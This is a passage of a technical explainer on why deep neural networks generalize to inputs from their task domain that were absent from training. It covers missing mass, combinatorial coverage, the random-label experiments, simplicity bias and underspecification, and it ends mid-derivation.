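# How deep networks handle inputs from their domain that were missing from training

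## Training sample, distribution and domain

Generalization is a trained model's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not among its training examples. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, in small steps, until the network's outputs match the labels that people have attached to a finite set of examples. In use, the network receives inputs that differ from all of those examples, and it classifies many of them correctly and some wrongly. Even a few errors are serious in some applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) name in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of how engineers gather evidence that learned systems are safe.

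One example is a classifier of British road signs for a car that will drive in the UK. Its *domain* is the set of all inputs that legitimately belong to the task, which here means every picture of a British road sign that the car's camera could take, including a sign behind a branch or under snow. An input belongs to the domain however rarely it occurs. The *data distribution* is the probabilities with which inputs and their correct labels occur in the task. Clean signs in daylight have most of the probability, and snow-covered signs have very little. The *training sample* is the finite set of labelled pictures the network learned from. Safety engineers also distinguish the input domain, which is everything a model can accept (any grid of pixels of the right size), from the operational domain, which is what its intended use can produce. From here on, "domain" without a qualifier means the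 operational domain.

### True error, training error and the gap between them

Write $f$ for the trained network, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the data distribution. The *true error* is the probability that the network mislabels a random draw from the distribution:

$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

The *training error* is the share of the $n$ training examples that the network gets wrong:

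$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *generalization gap* is the difference, $R(f)-R_S(f)$. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht give an example in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). A network with about 1.6 million parameters classified all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, without a mistake. On test images it was right about 86 percent of the time, so its gap was roughly 14 percentage points.

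Writers agree more on the formulas than on what to call them. Hardt and Recht note that some writers call the generalization gap "generalization error", while *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) uses that term for the true error. The terms "true error" and "generalization gap" avoid this ambiguity.

Nobody can compute the true error of a road-sign classifier, because nobody can write down the distribution of road-sign pictures. Engineers estimate it by keeping some labelled examples out of training, as a *held-out test set*, and counting the trained network's errors on them. The training examples can't serve this purpose, since the network was fitted to them. For $n$ fresh and independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds the error on those examples by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.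 With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, this is about 1.2 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar margin, at most one point either way, for a test set of that size.

The inequality does not depend on the size of the domain, so ten thousand test pictures are enough to estimate the average error to within about one percentage point, even if the domain holds billions of distinct inputs. But the guarantee covers only the average error, and it holds only if the test examples are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$.

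### Three ways an input can be missing

A *missing input* belongs to the domain, but the training sample contains no inputs of its kind. They may be absent by chance, because they are rare, or because they were excluded.

A kind of input can be missing from a training sample by chance or because it is rare, and the same formula applies to both cases. If the kind has probability $p$ and the sample consists of $n$ independent draws, the probability that the sample lacks it is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Some kinds are missing by chance when a domain contains so many, none of them unusual, that a sample of realistic size can't include them all. A kind is missing because of rarity when it is much less common than the rest. For example, a vehicle type that accounts for one picture in 50,000 will be absent from 67 percent of samples of 20,000. *A Systematic Review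 of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) treats pictures with rare weather or lighting, such as snow on a street sign in Florida, as low-probability draws from an unchanged distribution. Moving the cameras to another country, with other signs and another language, does change the distribution.

Both causes are compatible with the usual assumption of learning theory, that training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. More data from that distribution helps with both, though only slowly for very rare kinds of input.

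Excluding inputs from training breaks the assumption that training examples follow the true distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Cortes and colleagues describe this with a selection variable $s$, which equals 1 if a labelled example $z$ reaches the learner and 0 if it does not. Examples are drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, but the learner receives only those with $s=1$, which follow a different, biased distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. Examples are often excluded for mundane reasons, such as the cost of acquiring or labelling data. Ashmore and colleagues add that some scenarios are too dangerous to record.

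If collectors merely under-sample a kind, statisticians have a remedy. They multiply the cost of an error on each training example by

$$w(z)=\frac{\Pr[s=1]}{\Pr[s=1\mid z]},$$

so that if the collectors kept every daytime picture and one night picture in ten, each night picture counts ten times as much as a daytime one. Cortes and colleagues prove that with exact weights the expected training error of any fixed classifier equals its true error. Their proof assumes that every possible example has a non-zero chance of selection. Where the collectors kept no night pictures at all, the denominator is zero and there is nothing to reweight. A larger sample from the same collectors doesn't help either, because the probability of missing a night picture is 1 for every $n$. Night pictures still belong to the domain, since the car will drive at night.

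A test set split off from the same collection lacks the same kinds of input. Suppose that night pictures make up 10 percent of the distribution and that a network has an error rate of 2 percent on a test set of only daytime pictures. Ignoring sampling error, its true error rate could be anywhere from 1.8 percent, if it makes no errors at night, to 11.8 percent, if it gets every night picture wrong. In their own comparison of test sets, Recht and colleagues distinguish random sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows, from a systematic "distribution gap", which does not.

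### An example with 100,000 combinations

Suppose that pictures of vehicles vary in five factors: vehicle type, colour, camera angle, lighting and background. Each factor has ten values, and the network's task is to name the type. There are $10^5 = 100{,}000$ combinations. Let the data distribution be uniform, so that each combination has probability 1 in 100,000, and let the training sample consist of 20,000 independent draws. The probability that the sample lacks a given combination is

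$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000}\approx e^{-0.2}\approx 0.819.$$

About 82 percent of the combinations are therefore missing, by chance alone. Because the distribution is uniform, the missing mass, meaning the total probability of the kinds that the sample lacks, is also about 82 percent, so roughly four out of five pictures in a held-out test set will show a combination that is new to the network. Reducing the missing share to 1 percent would take about 460,000 draws, and collecting every combination would take about 1.2 million on average. A sixth factor with ten values would raise the number of combinations to a million, and the original 20,000 draws would miss 98 percent of them. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number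 of factors. One of its image sets, dSprites, also has five factors: the shape, scale, orientation and two position coordinates of a simple figure.

The figure of 82 percent makes the sample look poorer than it is. Software testers have a finer measure, which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply to training data. The $t$-way combinatorial coverage of a data set $D$ is

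$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

where $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of values for $t$ factors at a time and $D^t$ is the set of those that occur in the data. For the vehicle pictures it works out as follows.

| Factors taken together ($t$) | Possible combinations | Average appearances of each in 20,000 draws | Expected share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,000 | practically none |
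| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | practically none |
| 3 | 10,000 | 20 | practically none |
| 4 | 50,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% |

The sample may contain no red van seen from behind at dusk on a bridge, but it almost certainly contains red vans from behind, vans at dusk on bridges, and every other group of three of these values, about twenty times each. A network that can combine such parts therefore has many relevant examples to learn from. A value that is missing altogether is a much bigger problem. If the collectors left out one of the ten lighting conditions, the sample would lack 10,000 combinations however many pictures they took, as well as every pair and triple that includes that condition.

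All of these counts depend on the list of factors. Every new photograph differs from all earlier ones in some pixel, so an input can be called "missing" from training only if the domain has been divided into kinds. The choice of factors mattered when Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network classified 76 percent of the images correctly if all their pairs of factor values had occurred in training, and 51 percent if at least one pair was new. In early trials, however, the list contained no factor that changed with rotation, and coverage did not correlate with error. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of checks for AI systems, recommends dividing the application domain into a grid and checking whether each cell contains data, but only where the inputs can be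 described in a few dimensions. For open-ended domains, it calls for developers to have a strategy for handling new inputs during operation, such as logging them.

### Noise, corruption and new classes

Three other kinds of difficult input have large literatures of their own, and a missing input is none of them.

Adversarial pixel noise is a small pattern computed for a particular network and added to an image to change the network's answer. A camera usually would not produce the resulting image. Image corruption is a loss of quality that does not depend on the network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a widely used test with 15 types of corruption, including blur, sensor noise, pixelation and artificial fog, each at five levels of severity. Schott and colleagues note that blur and noise add a new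 factor of variation at test time, whereas their own tests only recombine or extend factors that already vary in training.

The line between corruption and rarity is not sharp, and according to Drenkow and colleagues it depends on what one assumes about the task. If real fog occurs where the car drives, a foggy picture is a rare member of the domain even if no training picture contains fog. If fog has zero probability in the task, a foggy test set is a change of distribution.

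An input from a new class has no correct answer among the network's labels. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a bird shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. The picture is a valid input for some other task. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) describe a network that sorts pictures into "vehicle" and "animal" after training on aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. A ship is new to that network, but "vehicle" is still the right answer, so the ship is an input from the domain that was missing from training. Tests that withhold subtypes from training create this situation on purpose.

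### Average error and worst error

Drenkow and colleagues call robustness "an overloaded term". Researchers use it for accuracy on a held-out test set, accuracy on altered images, performance in new domains and resistance to attack. In *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023) define *in-distribution robustness* as consistently good performance on instances from the model's training distribution, and *out-of-distribution robustness* as good performance on instances from a different distribution. They write that, in practice, developers use in-distribution robustness to detect underfitting and overfitting (a close fit to the training examples that does not carry over to new ones).

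"Consistently" can mean two things here: a low error on average, or a low error everywhere. The true error $R(f)$ is an average. If $g$ ranges over the kinds of input in the domain, the worst error is

$$\max_{g}\ \Pr\big[f(x)\neq y \mid x \in g\big].$$

True error and worst error can differ greatly. Suppose a network errs on 2 percent of ordinary pictures and 60 percent of pictures taken in snow at night, and the snowy night pictures make up half a percent of the distribution. Its true error is 2.3 percent and its worst error is 60 percent. Getting every snowy night picture right would lower the true error by only 0.3 percentage points. In the uniform vehicle example, a network that always fails on a single combination has a worst error of 100 percent and a true error of 0.001 percent.

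Work on altered images has the same division. Hendrycks and Dietterich average a classifier's accuracy over types of corruption, and they set this against adversarial robustness, which takes the worst small perturbation within a fixed budget. Even the worst case usually keeps an average inside it. The adversarial risk in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), by Robey and colleagues, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

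where $h$ is the classifier, $\ell$ the cost of an error and $\Delta$ the set of allowed perturbations. This takes the worst perturbation for each input and then averages over inputs, so a rare kind of input still counts for little. The worst case can also be a single ordinary input, which a test set will seldom contain but a search may find. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, searched for such in-distribution adversarial examples, misclassified inputs that are themselves possible draws from the data distribution, and found many.

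### "In-domain" and "in-distribution"

Authors define "distribution" and "domain" differently. In most current work, including *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "in-distribution" means consistent with the distribution behind the training data, and everything else is "out-of-distribution". Schott and colleagues accordingly call their withheld combinations out-of-distribution, although their paper's title places them "within the same domain". Kouw and Loog, in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), define a domain as a probability distribution, so changing only the frequencies produces a new domain. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), a broad survey, reserves "out-of-domain" for drastic changes, such as giving a cartoon to a network trained on photographs, and treats rare combinations of features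 as a distribution problem.

From here on, "in-domain" describes any input that belongs to the task, whether or not it could have been collected for the sample. A withheld bird species or combination of factors is in-domain, even where the researchers who withheld it call it "out-of-distribution". "In-distribution" refers to the data distribution of the task. A single input is in-distribution if it could be drawn from that distribution, and a set of inputs is in-distribution if its members also occur with the frequencies of that distribution. Each picture in a test set of only snow-covered British road signs is therefore in-domain, but the set is not in-distribution.

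## Why networks are often right on inputs they never saw

For any finite training sample of labelled pictures, some functions fit every picture in the sample but mislabel all the others in the domain. In classical learning theory, trained models avoid such functions because their capacity is limited. A model that can express only a few functions is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck, so if it fits, it has probably found a pattern that holds beyond the sample. Deep networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, and this explanation fails for them.

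### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the capacity of standard networks directly. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random label from the dataset's ten classes, so a frog might be labelled "truck". Nothing in these labels could help the networks classify new images. They then trained the networks with the same settings as for the true labels, and did the same with ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The runs below used no explicit regularizers, such as a penalty on large weights, which discourage fitting the training sample too closely.

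| Network and images | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 1.65 million weights, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Fully connected, 1.74 million weights, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Convolutional (Inception V3), ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones, and the networks could even fit images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input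 values each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the convolutional network had.

Only the labels changed between the two runs of the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but the generalization gap rose from 14 percentage points to 90. An explanation based only on the network's size, architecture or training method would apply equally to both runs, so a complete explanation must also involve how labels depend on images in real tasks. Regularizers don't supply the rest of the explanation, because adding random cropping and a weight penalty raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent.

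### Built-in symmetries

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a filter that has learned to respond to a wheel in the lower left corner also responds to a wheel in the upper right, even if no training picture had one there. This helps the network handle the many new pictures that differ from training pictures only by a shift.

The table shows how much the architecture matters to accuracy on new images. The convolutional network had slightly fewer weights than the fully connected one, but its test accuracy was 33 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues also passed CIFAR-10 images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters and fitted a kernel classifier to the output. A kernel classifier compares new inputs with the training examples. This classifier's test error was 17 percent, compared with 46 percent for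 a kernel classifier on the raw pixels.

Networks can also acquire a symmetry from data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) contrasts hard constraints such as weight sharing with soft preferences, which favour some solutions without excluding others. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in. Where the symmetry was only approximate, the networks with a soft preference did much better. The paper also cites a finding that vision transformers, which lack the convolutional constraint, can respond more consistently to shifted images after training than convolutional networks do. In practice, coarse sampling inside a convolutional network breaks its exact symmetry.

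Shift symmetry does not help with a vehicle type missing from the training sample, or with a car shown from behind for the first time. It also can't fully explain generalization, since the fully connected network lacks this symmetry and still does five times better than guessing.

### A preference for simple functions

Many settings of the weights fit the training sample equally well, and training ends at one of them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys research on which solutions gradient training tends to reach. The clearest case is a linear model, which predicts $w\cdot x$. When gradient training starts from $w=0$, each step adds a multiple of some training input to $w$, so $w$ is always a weighted sum of training inputs. Only one such sum fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm $\lVert w\rVert$ of all the exact fits.

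Suppose the only training input is $(1,1)$, with the correct output 2. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(100,-98)$ both fit it. Gradient training arrives at $(1,1)$, which has the smallest norm of all the weights that fit. For the new input $(1,0)$, these weights predict 1, while $(100,-98)$ predicts 100. But a small norm is not a reliable sign of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits, the test error of a minimum-norm classifier fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

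The preference may also come from the architecture. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. When the researchers drew the weights at random, the functions that came up often were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could considerably shorten each function's list of 128 outputs.

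Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias causes good generalization. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training half did no better than chance on the test half. The researchers then weakened the bias by starting a certain type of network from larger random weights. These networks also fitted the training half perfectly, but they made many more errors on the test half when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, networks with small and large initial weights both did badly. Networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also generalized worse the larger their initial weights were.

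The number of functions with a shortest description of $K$ bits grows roughly as $2^K$, so a learner without a strong preference for simple functions almost always ends up with a complex one. In an ordinary network, the probability of each such function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, which cancels the growth. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), describes the cancellation as exact. The weakened network still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one, but that was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

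Two recent theoretical results do not depend on gradient training at all. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit the data. If a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can represent the true function, they prove that a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$, chosen in this way, has an error of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

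up to logarithmic factors. A large network can imitate the small one in a vast number of ways, so weights that generalize take up most of the volume. With $W=1000$, $D=20$, $w=20$ and $d=4$, the numerator is 1.6 million, whereas the classical capacity measure grows as $W^2D^2$, here 400 million. The guarantee still needs millions of examples, and nobody can run this learner at a realistic size. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, prove a related result for two-layer networks that minimize the training loss. If a network of width $W_0$ can represent the task, a number of examples of order $W_0^2$ is enough for high accuracy, and extra width does no harm. For some tasks, fewer than about $W_0$ examples are too few for any such network.

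Why should simple functions be right about new inputs? Wilson's answer is a bound that extends the Hoeffding margin from the previous section. Give every possible function $f$ a weight $P(f)$ before looking at the data, with the weights summing to 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

for all $f$ at once. If functions with short descriptions get large weights, a network that compresses to $C$ bits has $\ln(1/P(f))\approx C\ln 2$. For 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 8 percentage points at 1,000 bits and 26 points at 10,000 bits. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 percent. For a network that has fitted random labels there is no short description, and the bound is empty, as it should be.

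Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that such bounds leave an explanatory gap. Whether a function counts as simple depends on the chosen code, and the bound is tight only if the functions that fit real data are short in that code. Some further fact about the world, or about how people collect and organize data, must explain why they are. The bound still holds for any trained network that someone has managed to compress, but it doesn't explain why a function with a short description can fit photographs of vehicles but not random labels.

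A simple function can also be wrong about missing inputs. If every bus in the training sample is red, "large and red" may be a simpler rule for identifying buses than one based on shape, but it will fail on a blue bus.

### Harmless fitting of noise

Real training samples contain wrong labels, and a network that fits its sample perfectly fits those too. It can still predict well, though statisticians long expected otherwise. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, uses the term *benign overfitting* for such cases. In the survey's account, which Sterkenburg and colleagues summarize, the learned function is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which makes the function fit the wrong labels and has little effect elsewhere.

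Having many weights can help a network get unseen inputs right. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises near the point where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Near the peak, a model may have very few ways to fit the data perfectly, while a larger model has many, including smoother ones. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a measure of effective dimension that fell as networks grew wider on handwritten digits and deeper on CIFAR-10, and that was about a thousand times smaller than the classical capacity measure. This is consistent with the idea that larger networks learn simpler functions, but the fact that the measure and the error fall together does not prove that one causes the other.

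Much of the evidence suggests that fitting wrong labels does some harm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, test error rose with every increase in the share of random labels. Madhow and Wang extend their theorem to corrupted labels, but if a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error is of order $W\varepsilon$, which for a wide network is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Benign overfitting explains why a perfect fit need not ruin average accuracy, but not why a network would be right about a kind of input missing from the sample. However, the capacity that lets a network fit wrong labels also lets it memorize rare examples with correct ones.

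### Broad pretraining

Developers often train a network on a large, general collection of data first and then on a smaller sample for their task, a step called fine-tuning. The large collection may include kinds of input that the smaller sample lacks, so fewer kinds are missing from the network's training as a whole.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet alone. They also fine-tuned BiT networks on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. On ImageNet's own held-out images, average accuracy was 75.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 86.2 percent for BiT. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions, it was 25.9 and 52.0 percent. The gain is much larger on ObjectNet, as one would expect if pretraining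 had supplied some of the kinds of image missing from ImageNet. But BiT is also a bigger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, and BiT still fails on almost half of ObjectNet.

Pretraining can add more than coverage. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on CIFAR-10 images with random labels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt a network's later learning from new images. Random labels carry no information about classes, so when this pretraining helped, the network must have learned something about the images themselves.

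### Outside the convex hull

A common informal explanation is that networks interpolate, filling in answers between training examples. (In the literature on benign overfitting, "interpolation" instead means a perfect fit to the training sample.) Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) examined this idea in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using a strict geometric definition. A new input counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

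With many dimensions almost everything lies outside. For points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball, the paper cites a theorem that the probability of landing in the hull tends to 0 or 1 as $d$ grows, depending on whether the number of training points is below or above

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For $d=100$ this threshold is about 11 trillion, and a small CIFAR-10 image already has 3,072 dimensions.

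Balestriero and colleagues show that new images are unlikely to fall in the hull of the training images, even though realistic images occupy only a thin region of the space of all pixel grids. This region, the data manifold, has far fewer dimensions than the full space, but the chance of landing in the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. A curved manifold can spread through many dimensions even if it is only a line. Using a network's internal features instead of pixels helps little. When they kept 10 randomly chosen features out of the 512 in a network pretrained on ImageNet, 90 percent of ImageNet test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 features it was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

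So networks do not succeed by interpolating in this sense, but this doesn't show that they can handle inputs far from anything in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that even in two dimensions, every point of a sample can lie outside the hull of the others. For example, a new point on a circle is always outside the polygon formed by the old ones, however close it is to them. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also calls the extent of extrapolation in image classification "significant yet limited". Nearly all test images lie outside the hull, both those the network gets right and those it gets wrong, so lying outside can't be what makes an input difficult.

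*Neural Expansion* (2026) offers a different geometric explanation. It measures how far one can move from each training input in a given direction before the network's answer changes. It argues that training lengthens these distances in most directions, and that a test input gets its class because it lies within these distances of training inputs of that class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the average distance and the test accuracy rose together over ten passes through the data, with a correlation of 0.99. Any two quantities that grow during training would correlate, so this is weak evidence that longer distances cause higher accuracy. The explanation also leaves open why the distances should be long in the directions of inputs with the same correct label.

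### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A preference for simple functions narrows the choice among functions that fit the training data, but still leaves more than one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy.

They begin with a textbook model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and early data determine only this difference. The values $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second it predicts under 5 percent. The forecast depends on where the fitting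 procedure started.

For images, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on held-out ImageNet images and 2.4 points on strongly pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on altered ones. On ObjectNet, which consists of ordinary photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, but two networks disagreed on 51 percent of the pictures on average, compared with 25 percent for ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Some of this increase is expected, because networks that are mostly wrong can give many different wrong answers. Pretraining reduced the disagreement, but pairs of BiT networks still differed on 25 percent of the ObjectNet pictures and 9 percent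 of the matching ImageNet pictures.

The medical experiment is closer to a test of inputs strictly missing from training. Ten networks learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again differing only in their random starting point for fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. Their performance varied more on these pictures than on the standard test set. Two networks with nearly identical calibration (how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right) on the familiar cameras differed clearly in calibration on the new one. The new-camera set held only 287 pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

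Such failures differ from those that the training data would cause in any model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the label in training, so any accurate model would have used them, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. In the underspecified case, a better model with the same held-out accuracy may exist, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Choosing the solution with the smallest norm does not solve this. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found two minimum-norm solutions with the same average error. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one solution's error, roughly tripled that error but hardly changed the other's.

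Held-out accuracy cannot settle the choice because it is an average that gives little weight to rare kinds of input and none to excluded kinds. If the missing kinds have a total probability of 0.1 percent, getting all of them wrong instead of right raises the true error by only 0.1 percentage points, about the standard deviation between seeds on ImageNet. A network's behavior on such inputs then depends on its architecture, its pretraining and its preference for simple functions, and on the random seed where these do not determine it.

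## Rare kinds of input and what a sample misses

The total probability of the missing kinds of input, called the *missing mass*, limits how much they can add to a network's true error. In the vehicle example, the missing mass was 82 percent because all 100,000 combinations were equally common. Most real domains contain a few common kinds and very many rare ones. When the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the distribution, it has a *long tail*. As a sample from a long-tailed distribution grows, it soon covers most of the probability, but even a very large sample misses some.

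### The expected missing mass

Suppose that a domain has $N$ kinds of input, that kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, and that the sample consists of $n$ independent draws. The sample lacks kind $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, and in that case the kind adds $p_i$ to the missing mass $M_n$. The expected missing mass is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

A kind of input adds most to this sum if its probability is about $1/n$. Much more common kinds add little because the sample almost certainly contains them, and much rarer kinds add little because each has so little probability. The missing mass of an actual sample stays close to the expected value. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) cites a bound of $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$ on the probability that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more. For 50,000 draws, they differ by less than 0.9 percentage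 points with 95 percent confidence.

In the Zipf distribution, a standard model of a long tail, the $i$-th most common kind has a probability proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 kinds, the most common one has a probability of 8.8 percent and the rarest about one in 570,000. The formula gives the following expected values, with 50,000 equally common kinds for comparison.

| Draws | Kinds in the sample (Zipf) | Kinds seen exactly once (Zipf) | Missing mass (Zipf) | Missing mass (equal frequencies) |
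|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,300 | 1,800 | 37% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 12,700 | 8,500 | 17% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 41,100 | 11,900 | 2.4% | 0.005% |

After 50,000 draws from the Zipf distribution, the sample is missing three quarters of the kinds, but together those kinds have only 17 percent of the probability. After 500,000 draws, almost no future inputs would belong to a missing kind if all kinds were equally common, but under the Zipf distribution one in 42 still would.

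### The Good–Turing estimate

Nobody knows the true frequencies of the kinds in a real domain, but the sample itself contains evidence about what it lacks. Alan Turing developed a way to use this evidence while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. If $K_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

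$$\widehat{M}=\frac{K_1}{n}.$$

To see why this works, we can set aside one of the $n$ draws and check whether its kind occurs among the other $n-1$. The probability that it does not is the expected missing mass of a sample of $n-1$ draws. Doing this for every draw and averaging the results gives the share of draws whose kind occurs only once, $K_1/n$. In the Zipf example, a sample of 50,000 contains about 8,500 such kinds, so the estimate is 17 percent. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains that the missing mass also helps biologists work out how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of genetic variation.

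*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to inputs that nobody has sorted into kinds. It counts a new input as missing if no training input lies within a chosen distance of it, so the result depends on the choice of distance.

The absolute error of the estimate is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds its worst-case mean squared error at $0.617/n$, so the typical error for 50,000 draws is at most about 0.35 percentage points. The relative error can still be large when little mass is missing. If every kind in the sample occurs at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though the domain may contain many kinds too rare to have appeared. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution. The estimate also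 gives no information about excluded inputs, such as the night pictures in the road-sign example, because none of them occurs in the sample even once.

### From rare kinds to learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training sample grows. For deep networks it often follows a power law, in which the error is roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ for some small exponent $\beta$. A long tail could produce such a curve. Suppose that a network is right about every kind in its sample and wrong about a fixed share of the missing ones, so that its error is proportional to the missing mass. Let the frequencies fall as $p_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, and let the list of kinds have no end. After $n$ draws, the missing kinds are mostly those with a probability below $1/n$. They start at about rank $k\propto n^{1/\alpha}$, and all kinds beyond rank $k$ have a total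 probability proportional to $k^{1-\alpha}$. Hence
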